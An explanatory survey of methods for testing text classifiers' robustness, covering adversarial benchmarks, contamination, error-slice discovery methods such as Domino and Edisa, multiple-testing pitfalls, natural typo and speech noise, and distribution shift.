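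Wang and colleagues argue that the texts reveal weaknesses that different models share. Their evidence is that ELECTRA, which was not used to select them, averaged 41.7, lower than RoBERTa's 50.2. But ELECTRA's average is low mainly because it did worse than guessing on two of the sentence-pair tasks. On film reviews, the two models scored 58.6% and 58.5%.

A new model that scores high avoids many of the old models' mistakes, but it may make others that nobody has searched for. Researchers also still use the old search programs. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed LLMs, measured robustness with AdvGLUE++, a later collection of texts made with programs such as TextBugger and TextFooler.

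Some older tests have become too easy. Gupta and colleagues examined 101 pairings of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. In 14 of them, at least one fine-tuned model was more than 90% accurate on its usual test data and lost no more than three points on the data meant to be harder. Their best sentiment classifier scored 95.7% on film reviews that people had edited to change the label. Other tests were still difficult. For example, the best score was 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI, where people had written sentence pairs to mislead models.

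Public benchmarks can also end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen the altered texts with their labels will score too high on them. If it has seen only the originals, it will score too high on those, and the loss from altering them will look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that has memorized the originals and gets all of them right but every altered version wrong. Memorization could explain part of the losses on MMLU, since the original questions have been public for years.

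AdvGLUE keeps its test set private to try to prevent this. Developers submit their model to a server, which runs the test and returns the scores. However, about a tenth of the data is public. The attacks also started from sentences in GLUE's public development data, so a model may have been trained on the originals.

The safest test for a new classifier uses recent texts that have never been public, with new perturbations and a new search for adversarial examples against that classifier. The tester can still run a fixed benchmark to compare the classifier with older models. Testers who want to reuse the new texts on later models should keep them private.

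## Grouping the failures into error slices

To support a general claim such as "the model does badly on reviews that contain a negation", the tester has to find texts that share the feature and show that the model does worse on them than on others.

### The definition of an error slice

Where Hua and colleagues set a fixed threshold for accuracy, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compare the slice with the rest of the data. Let S be 1 for texts in the group and 0 for all others, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A group is an error slice if

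$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid S=1\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid S=0\big] + \varepsilon$$

With this loss, the two expected values are the error rates inside and outside the group. The tester chooses the margin ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues used ten percentage points of accuracy.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares the slice with all the data, including the slice itself. This makes the gap smaller than a comparison with the remaining texts would. If the slice contains a share s of the texts, its gap to the whole is 1 − s times its gap to the rest. For example, if half the texts have an error rate ten points higher than the other half, their error rate is only five points above the overall rate.

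Both definitions refer to expected loss, the average loss over all texts of that kind, not only those in the test set. A high error rate on a few dozen texts is therefore evidence of an error slice, but the rate may be different on the next few dozen.

A slice's size also matters, because a tiny slice may not be worth fixing. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures: coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall in the slice, and the error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the slice divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 80 errors and 12 of them are in a slice of 60 texts, the slice's coverage is 15% and its error ratio is 12/48, or 0.25. A slice with a vague description, such as "complex problems", can have high coverage but a low error ratio, because it also includes many texts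 that the model gets right.

### Naming the feature first

The simpler way to find an error slice is to choose a feature, collect every text that has it, and compare error rates. For example, texts containing a typo form a slice. Each of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's rewording rules also defines a slice, made up of the texts the rule applies to.

A program can easily detect features such as length or the presence of a certain word. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at 20 popular text projects on a platform for sharing test results and found that developers used almost only features like these. Features that depend on meaning are harder to detect. When the team searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews about location. They found 65% with a longer list of expressions, which they wrote after reading many of those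 reviews.

The program SemSlicer asks an LLM a yes-or-no question about every text, such as whether it is related to Muslims. The prompt can include a few solved examples. Collecting one slice from 6,000 online comments cost about $1.70 with the most accurate automatic version, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

The team tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members were known. Seven of these had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's versions of the slices were far from exact, but they revealed all seven, with one false alarm, a slice of texts about gay people in a hate-speech detection test. The classifier got 70.6% of the true slice right but only 63.8% of SemSlicer's version. SemSlicer may have included some of the texts about trans people, on which the classifier scored 53.3%.

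This approach only finds weaknesses that the tester thinks of looking for.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

A slice discovery method starts from the model's answers on labelled data and looks for groups that resemble each other and contain many errors. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Domino uses a model that gives pictures and written descriptions similar numbers if they match.
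2. Look for clusters of inputs with similar embeddings, correct labels and model predictions, so that errors of the same kind tend to end up together.
3. Find the written description whose embedding best fits each cluster.

To measure how often this works, the team created 1,235 test cases with known error slices. In some, one kind of input was rare in the training data, in others an irrelevant feature usually accompanied the label, and in others part of the data had wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

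These cases consisted of images and brain-activity recordings, so they don't show how well Domino works on text. A later method by Yu and colleagues outperforms Domino on Domino's own benchmark. It searches directly for a group with a high loss whose members are close neighbours of one another. Of the ten examples it placed most firmly in a slice, 47% to 61% belonged there, depending on the type of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino.

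### How Edisa finds error slices in text

Hua and colleagues adapted this approach to text classification. Their method, Edisa, describes each datapoint by three lists of numbers:

- Z, an embedding of the text, which Edisa first compresses to 128 numbers
- p, the probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels
- E, the error distance, which is Y − p, where Y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label

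Suppose a classifier gives the sentence about the suffering child a probability of 0.3 for "negative" and 0.7 for "positive". The correct label is negative, so Y is (1, 0) and E is (0.7, −0.7). If the classifier had given "negative" a probability of 0.9, E would be (0.1, −0.1). The error distance therefore reflects both whether the classifier was wrong and by how much.

Edisa assumes that the datapoints come from a fixed number of clusters, 128 in most of the experiments. In each cluster, Z, E and p vary around typical values according to a normal distribution. The method scores how well datapoint d fits cluster j as follows:

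$$L(d,j) = P(j)\; P(Z_d\mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(E_d\mid j)^{\lambda_E}\; P(p_d\mid j)^{\lambda_p}$$

P(j) is the cluster's share of the data, and the exponents control how much each kind of information counts. An exponent of 0 would remove that kind of information.

Edisa finds the clusters with expectation-maximization. It calculates how well each datapoint fits each cluster, uses this to update each cluster's typical values and spread, and repeats both steps until the clusters stabilize. It then assigns each datapoint to the cluster it fits best. The clusters with low accuracy are the error slices.

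Fitting requires labelled validation texts, but the purpose is to find errors in text that nobody has labelled. Without a label, Y and therefore E are unknown. Edisa calculates what E would be for each possible label and adds up the results:

$$L(t,j) = P(j)\; P(Z_t\mid j)^{\gamma}\,\Big(\sum_{y} P(E_t^{(y)}\mid j)^{\lambda_E}\Big)\, P(p_t\mid j)^{\lambda_p}$$

For the review sentence, E would be (0.7, −0.7) if the correct label were negative and (−0.3, 0.3) if it were positive. Edisa flags a text as error-prone if the slice that fits it best is an error slice. In effect, it flags texts that resemble the classifier's earlier mistakes in content and confidence.

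Since the true error distance is available only during fitting, relying on it heavily makes Edisa worse at flagging new texts. Hua and colleagues tested this on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Raising λ_E from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the share of flagged datapoints that were errors from 60% to 37%.

### How many flagged texts were real errors

The DEIM benchmark tests whether a slice discovery method can find errors in unlabelled text, whether its slices correspond to recognizable features, and whether the results can improve the classifier. Hua and colleagues used nine datasets, of which six cover standard tasks such as judging grammar, film reviews and sentence pairs, and three contain online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows the share of flagged datapoints that the classifier had misclassified, averaged over the nine datasets.

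| How the datapoints were chosen | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| at random | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

For the last two rows, the team took as many datapoints from the test set as Edisa had flagged. A random sample of the whole test set should contain errors at the model's overall error rate, so these BERT classifiers misclassified almost a third of their test texts on average. On film reviews, the error rate was about 22%, whereas the BERT classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* misclassified only 7.3%. Errors are easier to find when there are many, so Edisa might do less well with a properly trained classifier. It did worst with ELECTRA, the most accurate of the three models.

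Edisa's lead over confidence also came largely from the two toxic-comment datasets. On comments that mention gender, 65.4% of the datapoints Edisa flagged for BERT were errors, compared with 50.2% of the least confident ones. On comments that mention race, it was 73.6% compared with 48.6%. But BERT misclassified about 43% of all the gender comments and 40% of all the race comments, which is not much better than guessing between two labels. On the other six datasets, an average of 57.2% of the datapoints Edisa flagged were errors, compared with 52.4% of the least confident ones.

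Some individual results depend on very few texts. On the grammar task, Edisa flagged only 38 sentences for BERT, and 24 of them were errors, compared with 21 of the 38 sentences on which BERT had the lowest confidence. Small changes to the settings could remove this advantage. When the team compressed the embedding to 64 numbers instead of 128, the share of flagged sentences that were errors fell from 63% to 44% on this task. Results on QNLI were much more stable.

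Edisa also needs plenty of labelled data. Hua and colleagues recommend a validation set at least twice the size of the test set. A tester with few labelled texts may do almost as well by reading the texts the classifier is least confident about.

### Whether the slices have recognizable features

To help explain the slices, Hua and colleagues assembled 38 features that programs can detect, including sentence length, negation, comparisons, the number of prepositions, and mentions of religion or gender. Some slices are easy to interpret. In the grammar task, one slice contained sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", and another contained faulty superlatives, such as "a kindest answer".

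For a more systematic test, the team took misclassified texts that shared one feature as targets, mixed them with an equal number of randomly chosen texts, and checked how well Edisa gathered the targets into error slices. On average, the error slices captured 59% of the targets (recall), but only 19% of the texts in the slices were targets (precision). Domino's results were similar, with 54% recall and 19% precision.

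Edisa's precision was puzzlingly low, between 7% and 9% on five of the nine datasets. If half the texts in each mixture are targets, putting every text into an error slice would give a precision of at least 50%, so the team may have used a different mixture or calculated precision in another way. The reported results give little reason to trust a slice without reading its texts.

On real data, the team compared how common each feature was inside and outside each error slice, and treated significant differences as possible explanations for the errors. This can be misleading, because Edisa clusters texts partly by content. A cluster of long questions will differ from other texts in length and word order even if neither is related to the errors. Testing an explanation also requires comparing error rates between texts with and without the feature.

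### Using the slices to improve a classifier

Hua and colleagues used Edisa's results to improve classifiers in three ways. One is selective prediction, in which the classifier declines to answer on the flagged texts and someone else has to classify them. Accuracy on the remaining texts rose by an average of 3.1 points across all models and datasets, 1.4 points more than when the classifier declined the same number of low-confidence texts.

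In flipping, a program changes the classifier's answer on the flagged texts. This is riskier, because it spoils every answer that was right. If there are two labels and a share e of m flagged texts are errors, flipping them changes accuracy on N texts by

$$\frac{m\,(2e-1)}{N}$$

so it helps only if more than half the flagged texts are errors. On QNLI, Edisa flagged 313 of 5,463 texts for BERT. Of these, 188 were errors and 125 were not, so flipping them all gains 63 right answers, or about 1.2 points.

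The average gain from flipping was 1.8 points, but most of it came from the toxicity datasets where the classifiers were very inaccurate. On the other six datasets, flipping raised BERT's accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points. ELECTRA's average accuracy across all nine datasets fell slightly.

Active learning can use the flagged texts to choose which new training data to label. Starting with 1% of the QNLI training data, the team repeatedly trained BERT, used Edisa to flag texts in the unused part, and added those texts with their labels. Over ten runs, this gave significantly higher accuracy than the other selection methods when the training set had between 3,000 and 10,000 datapoints. By 16,000, choosing the texts BERT was least confident about worked about as well. Edisa therefore mainly helps reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, though the evidence comes from one task and one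 model.

### Describing the errors in words

Edisa finds clusters first and looks for features afterwards. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced PREMISE, a method that searches directly for combinations of words that are more common in misclassified texts than in others. For example, if a model that answers questions about pictures often fails on questions containing both "how" and "many", it may have trouble counting. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" together with either "color" or "colour". These patterns are easy to check, but PREMISE cannot describe a feature such as sarcasm unless particular words usually accompany it.

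Edisa does not work directly with GPT-style language models, but an LLM can help describe another LLM's errors. Stringham and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems labelled with 49 skills, and on exam questions labelled by subject. They first used the labels to find groups in which the model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then checked whether automatic methods described the same groups, and had another LLM rate the match from 1 to 5.

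The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the questions the model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. This method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the subject. A method that first clustered the questions by their embeddings never scored above 3.25. But the ratings only measure whether the known groups appear among the descriptions, so false descriptions don't lower a method's score. An LLM that sees only the errors also can't determine whether a feature is more common among them than in the rest of the data.

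Slices can also group tasks instead of texts. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) grouped the tasks given to LLM systems that repair software, partly by how the system approached each one. When developers change the system, they can test a few tasks from each slice to find where performance may have got worse.

### Ordinary texts and perturbed texts

Edisa and PREMISE look for slices in unperturbed text. These texts were collected before anyone knew how the model would classify them, so the error rate of a complete group is a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong on such texts. Texts produced by a search don't provide a fair estimate. For example, TextFooler returns a text only if the model misclassifies it, so the error rate of its successful attacks is 100%, whatever the texts have in common.

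Testing each text repeatedly can distort the results even when the changes are random. If a tester counts a text as a failure when any of ten random typos produces a wrong answer, "texts with typos" will look like an error slice even if a single typo doesn't lower accuracy on average. For the same reason, long texts will look fragile if the search makes more attempts on them than on short ones.

| Group | How the tester got the texts | What the error rate measures |
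|---|---|---|
| reviews with a negation | from an ordinary test set | how often the model misclassifies such reviews |
| reviews with a typo | one random typo in every review | how often it misclassifies reviews with one such typo |
| reviews with both | one random typo in every review with a negation | how often it misclassifies such reviews when they contain a typo |
| reviews that a search altered | kept because the model got them wrong | nothing, since it is always 100% |

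The number of clusters is also hard to interpret when the errors were found by search. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched for questions that LLMs get wrong and clustered them. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.86), which the paper takes as a sign that their failures are more varied. But these models also had more failures to cluster, so the number of clusters might rise even if the failures were no more varied.

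To find out which kinds of text are vulnerable to a perturbation, a tester can give every original text the same number of random changes and then compare groups of originals. The tester has to remove invalid texts first, because a group whose correct labels have changed will look like an error slice. The DEIM experiments did not include perturbations, so they don't show whether the texts Edisa flags are also the ones a classifier would get wrong after typos or paraphrasing.

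### When the rest of the group does no worse

A discovered slice can be misleading even if all its texts share an obvious feature. Suppose a test set contains 200 sarcastic reviews and the model gets 16 of them wrong, an error rate of 8%, the same as for other reviews. An algorithm that looks for similar texts with many errors might return 20 sarcastic reviews, including 14 of the 16 errors. Someone who reads this slice is likely to conclude that the model can't handle sarcasm, because the algorithm left out most of the sarcastic reviews the model got right.

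Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw such false conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of up to 20 images from Domino, another method called PlaneSpot, or a random selection of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The team then looked for more images matching each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on other images of the same kind of object.

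| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| random errors | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Across all three sources, 51% of the descriptions that the team could check were correct. How well a description fitted the images did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. The students also interpreted the same slices differently. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from these two methods.

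The study used images and a small number of students, and groups of texts may be easier or harder to describe. But any method that selects examples partly because the model got them wrong has the same problem. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of slice discovery in general. They suggest using it to form hypotheses that the tester can then check with a tool such as SemSlicer, which tries to collect every text with the hypothesized feature.

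Finding every member of a slice can require a lot of labelling. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this work on a dataset of toxic comments. In their method, a small classifier learns to recognize members of a slice from the internal representations of an LLM, Llama 3.1, and a person labels the comments the classifier is least sure about. These labels become new training data, and the process repeats.

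For a slice called "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 labelled comments, 2% of the 12,504 available. A few hundred labels were enough to recognize slices that mention a group, such as women or Christians, probably because certain words identify them. Slices based on reactions, such as "sad", were harder to recognize.

High accuracy can be misleading here, because if only 20% of comments belong to a slice, a program that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. People had also already defined the categories used as slices in this experiment. The method learned to recognize which comments belonged to them, but it did not discover the categories or show that the model did badly on them.

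### How many features the tester tried

Even with the complete group, a high error rate can be due to chance. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 8% of all texts, and a tester finds that it misclassified 12 of the 60 texts that contain a comparison. That is 20%, when about five errors would be normal. If comparisons made no difference, the probability of at least 12 errors would be

$$p=\sum_{i=12}^{60}\binom{60}{i}\,0.08^{\,i}\,0.92^{\,60-i}\approx 0.0025$$

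This is strong evidence if the tester had only comparisons in mind from the start. If the tester tried all 38 DEIM features and picked the most striking result, the evidence is much weaker. The probability that at least one of 38 irrelevant features would produce a result this extreme, assuming the tests are independent, is

$$1-(1-0.0025)^{38}\approx 0.09$$

which is above the usual 5% threshold. Features such as length and the number of prepositions overlap, so the tests are not really independent. The Bonferroni correction avoids this assumption by multiplying p by the number of tests, and gives just under 0.10.

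Hua and colleagues tested each feature in each error slice at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple tests. With ten error slices, that would be 380 tests, and up to 19 features could pass by chance. The problem gets worse when a program tries combinations of features. According to Hedderich and colleagues, some pattern-finding methods return hundreds of thousands of "significant" patterns even from small datasets.

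PREMISE limits the number of patterns by keeping one only if it makes the data shorter to describe. Suppose the 60 texts are part of a test set of 1,000 with 80 errors, and that they all contain a certain word. Somebody who knows which texts the model got wrong can state which ones contain the word slightly more briefly by listing them separately for right and wrong answers. The saving is

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{60}-\log_2\binom{80}{12}-\log_2\binom{920}{48}\approx 9.6\ \text{bits}$$

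But the description must also identify the word, which takes about 13.3 bits for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so by this simplified calculation the pattern would not be worth keeping. A larger vocabulary requires more bits, much as the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

When testers don't know in advance how many slices they will examine, they can use the method in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which gives them a budget for false alarms. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery adds to it.

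The most convincing check is to repeat the comparison on fresh data. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) do this for tabular data in *SubROC*. They search for weak groups in one part of the data and test those groups on another. For each group, they draw 1,000 random sets of the same size and mix of labels, and count how many have results at least as bad. They still correct for the number of groups they test, but they test far fewer groups than they searched.

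A tester can do the same with text by writing down the feature, and a rule for deciding which texts have it, before looking at the new results. The tester then collects all the texts with that feature from data that played no part in the search, including the ones the model gets right. If the tester checks only one feature, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. With 60 new texts and an overall error rate of 8%, nine or more errors would be significant at the 5% level.

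The error rate in the new texts will usually be lower than in the first set, because the tester picked the feature for its unusually high rate. If the true rate is 20%, a check with 60 texts will confirm the slice 87% of the time. If it is 15%, the same check will confirm the slice only 56% of the time, so the tester should collect more texts if possible. For a feature that occurs in 3% of texts, finding even 60 examples means searching about 2,000 texts.

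## What the slices say about failures in use

Suppose a tester finds that a classifier does badly on mistyped messages, and checks complete groups of texts to make sure the slice is not misleading. The tester might still draw three conclusions about the classifier in use, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can fail this way. | a valid perturbed text that it gets wrong, in repeated runs if its answers vary |
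| It does fail this way on real inputs. | labelled messages from users, with more errors among those that have the feature than among the rest |
| This accounts for much of its error. | the same error rates, and the share of all messages that have the feature |

Finding a typo or paraphrase that causes an error proves only that the model can fail. A test with random typos also gives some evidence of how the model handles real inputs, but only if the typos resemble those that users make.

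Nor does a search reveal how likely a failure is. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, explain why the distance from an input to the nearest one that changes the answer is a poor measure of risk from accidents. What matters is how probable each harmful change is. For text, the chance that an accidental change flips the answer would be

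$$q_{\text{use}}(x)=\sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\;\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq f(x)]$$

where p(x′|x) is the probability that somebody who means to write x will write x′. Suppose one misspelling changes the answer for sentence A, and 20 do so for sentence B. If people often make the one in A and almost never make the 20 in B, sentence A is at greater risk, although a search would find more failures for B. Scher and Trügler tested their method on small tables of numbers, such as weather measurements for predicting fog at an airport. For text, the hard part is estimating p.

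### How many of the errors a slice contains

Suppose 3% of the messages a classifier receives are badly typed. It misclassifies 15% of these and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is

$$0.03\times 15\% + 0.97\times 5\% = 5.3\%$$

The badly typed messages contribute 0.45 points of this, or about 8.5% of all errors, even though the classifier is three times as likely to fail on them as on the others.

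Repairing the weakness would remove even fewer than 8.5% of the errors. If the classifier became as accurate on badly typed messages as on the rest, the overall error rate would fall from 5.3% to 5.0%, a reduction of about 6%. The classifier would probably still make the other mistakes on badly typed messages.

In general, if a slice makes up a share s of the messages and its error rate is r times that of the others, its share of all errors is

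$$\frac{s\,r}{1+s\,(r-1)}$$

With r = 3, a slice would have to make up a quarter of all messages to contain half of the errors.

Measuring this share precisely takes many labels. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 30 badly typed ones and 53 errors, of which four or five would be in badly typed messages. The estimate of 8.5% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Labeling 300 badly typed messages and 700 others, then combining the two error rates using the formula, reduces the margin to about 3.3 points with the same number of labels. The tester still needs to know what share of the traffic is badly typed, but can count such messages without knowing their correct categories.

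The calculation also doesn't show whether the typos cause the extra errors. People who type badly may also write shorter or angrier messages, or write in a second language. The tester can check this by correcting the typos in a sample and running the classifier again, as Náplava and colleagues did with Czech sentences and a translation system.

A slice that contains few of the errors can still deserve attention. If the badly typed messages all come from the same 3% of users, each message those users write has a 15% chance of being misclassified. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If each mistake on a badly typed message did ten times as much harm as any other mistake, these messages would account for almost half of the total harm.

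### How much noise people produce

The frequency argument depends on how much noise real messages contain, and synthetic tests can overestimate or underestimate this. *NoiseQA* (2021) compares simulated and natural errors in questions put to a question-answering system. The simulated keyboard errors affected 23.9% of the words, whereas people who typed the questions made errors in 7.4%. For speech, the simulation underestimated the errors, as speech-recognition software got 17% of the words wrong when a synthetic voice read the questions and 31% when people did.

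Counts of unusual words are a poor substitute for measuring errors. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* cites a 2013 study in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a standard vocabulary. But so were 17% of the words in edited English, presumably because names and technical terms are often missing.

### Misspellings from Wikipedia

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected misspellings that people had made by searching Wikipedia edit histories for pairs of words that differed by a single character. They found 3,300 to 15,000 misspellings in each of six languages. They then fine-tuned nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters and replaced 9% to 15% of the words in the test texts with misspellings.

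The results closest to ordinary text classification come from SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests in seven categories. The misspellings lowered accuracy on SNIPS by less than one point on average across languages. On sentence pairs, they lowered it by an average of 4.4 to 6.5 points, depending on the model, and by as much as 10.6 points in English.

The sentence pairs were also longer, and an English pair contained almost four misspelt words on average, compared with 1.3 in an English request. The difference may therefore be due to the number of errors as well as the task. For a third task, finding names, the team used simulated keyboard errors because the Wikipedia list contained few names, so the overall average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 points include both human and simulated errors.

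In mT5, the only model family with several sizes, the paper's averages show that the largest model lost the least (2.27 points), followed by the smallest (2.47), while the second-smallest lost the most (2.95). These averages support the paper's claim that the largest model was the most robust, but contradict its claim that the smallest was the most vulnerable.

Researchers decide how many misspellings to insert, even when the misspellings are ones people have made. This matters in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025), which tested six freely downloadable models on four sets of math problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

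| Change to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 68.8% |
| punctuation marks inserted, lowest rate | 67.2% |
| punctuation marks inserted, highest rate | 65.2% |
| typos in important words, meant to mislead a model | 66.9% |
| misspellings from Wikipedia | 60.6% |

Alavi and colleagues conclude that human typos are the most damaging kind of noise, but the ranking in the table may mostly reflect how much of the text changed. In the one example they print with the Wikipedia misspellings, about four words in ten have changed, whereas the example with misleading typos contains only two misspelt words. The Wikipedia misspellings turn "She eats three for breakfast" into "The eats three por breakfast", and "with" into "Width". Few people write like this, and some of the replacements are ordinary words with another meaning.

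The noise did less harm when the model chose from a list of answers. Qwen3-4B lost 24.6 points on school problems with numerical answers, but only 6.4 on multiple-choice questions. Classification also involves choosing from a list, so the smaller loss is probably the better guide to how much noise would harm a classifier.

Alavi and colleagues asked the same model each problem ten times and took the most common answer. Average accuracy rose to 78.9% on clean problems and 70.2% on misspelt ones, but the gap remained about as large as before, since a misspelling tends to mislead the model in the same way each time.

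Dense noise can also change a text's meaning. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a study of legal questions from people without lawyers, gives an example with a typo every four words, in which swapping two letters turned "on demand" into "no demand". The paper reports that typos affected some models much more than others, perhaps enough to change their ranking, but calls this evidence preliminary.

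### Typing and speaking

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (August 2026), Hu, Segura and colleagues compared typing errors with the ways speech differs from writing. They tested five freely downloadable models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. A program added typing errors to the questions, such as neighbouring-key slips and missing spaces. To imitate speech, an LLM rewrote each question in a conversational style, in the style of a prepared talk, or as a dictation tool might tidy it up.

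Typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0% of its original level, and the spoken versions lowered it by 9.7%. The largest drop among the spoken versions, 24.1%, came when the LLM compressed the question into textbook language. Some of these rewrites changed the question's meaning. On the items where an LLM judged the meaning to be unchanged, the drop was 14.9%.

The results again depended on the kind of answer. Speech did more harm than typing errors when the model had to work out a number or write a program. On the two multiple-choice sets, the two did not differ measurably, and each spoken version or typing error lowered the score by 0.7 to 5.0 points.

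Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then dropped sharply. Making three edits to each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit to each of 50%, perhaps because a model can work out a lightly damaged word from the readable ones. Náplava and colleagues had found a roughly straight-line decline with other systems, so the pattern is not universal. Testers should therefore measure accuracy at their users' actual error rate, because scaling down the loss measured at a higher rate could give the wrong answer.

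Step-by-step reasoning reduced some of the losses. On 164 school mathematics problems, replacing letters at random lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. A conversational style still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with reasoning, compared with 6.4 without. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that typing errors may be less of a problem for models that reason before they answer.

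Hu and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates for the strongest assistants in use. Their spoken-style questions were not recorded from speech, so they contain none of the speech-recognition errors that *NoiseQA* found when people read questions aloud. Those errors might well reduce performance more than a conversational style does.

### Comparing the model with people

If a model changes its answer when a text changes, it helps to know whether people would do the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains answers from both models and people. Its 800 texts include 200 original descriptions of medical cases. In some of the altered versions, an LLM changed or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful. In others, it turned the case into a conversation between doctor and patient, or a summary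 of that conversation.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed a test or other resource. Three medical students from a group of 36, whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered each question. No student saw two versions of the same case.

The students were much more willing than the models to let patients manage at home, with a difference of about 37%. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the altered ones. With a for an original answer and b for the answer to the altered version,

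$$MI=\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measure is unsuitable for a model that almost always gives the same answer. A model that answers "no" to 98% of the cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of only 0.14 bits, because its answers vary so little, while someone who answers "yes" to half the cases and is just as consistent scores 1 bit. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so they would have scored low on these questions even if they had never changed an answer. The evidence that they were more sensitive than the students is therefore weak.

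The conversations and summaries had the opposite effect. When students read the summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often, but the models' average answers hardly changed. The summaries may have left out symptoms, in which case the students were right to answer differently. The models may also have had little room to change, since their answers were already one-sided.

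The study has no correct answers, so it measures consistency, not error. The students often disagreed with each other about the same case. Even so, the design is useful for a tester who is unsure whether a perturbation should matter. If people who see only the altered text also answer differently from those who saw the original, the original label may no longer apply.

### When a small loss matters

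Many systems let a classifier decide cases alone when it is confident and send the rest to a person. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that, for example, at least 95% of the automatic decisions are right. A small loss of accuracy can bring that share below the target.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (October 2026) tested this with thresholds set on 1,000 clean texts. Typos in 10% of the words, or a mixture of typos and other noise, lowered the accuracy of a decision model called Jev by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. Missing accents made no detectable difference. Some of the added errors were in decisions that the system accepted automatically, and they pushed the accuracy of those decisions below the target. For example, if 95.5% of automatic decisions are right on clean text, a loss of one point is enough to miss a 95% target.

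This test added only random noise to Jev's inputs, so the failed guarantee is a problem for ordinary use too. Setting the threshold on a sample of real messages, typos included, would avoid most of this problem.

### Whether robustness carries over to new kinds of text

Testers often hope that a model that handles artificial changes will also handle natural distribution shift, such as messages from a new group of users. The largest early test of this idea, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 models trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

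They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. One of their examples has a model that scores 80% on the usual test and 75% on new data, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both, but it loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the usual test. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

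$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{usual}}(f)\big)$$

If β predicts 74% for the first model and 79% for the second, their effective robustness is +1 and −3 points.

The new data included ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that some of the team had helped collect by imitating the original procedure. Robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and simulated fog, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05, practically zero. Only training on much larger and more varied collections of images helped with several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small.

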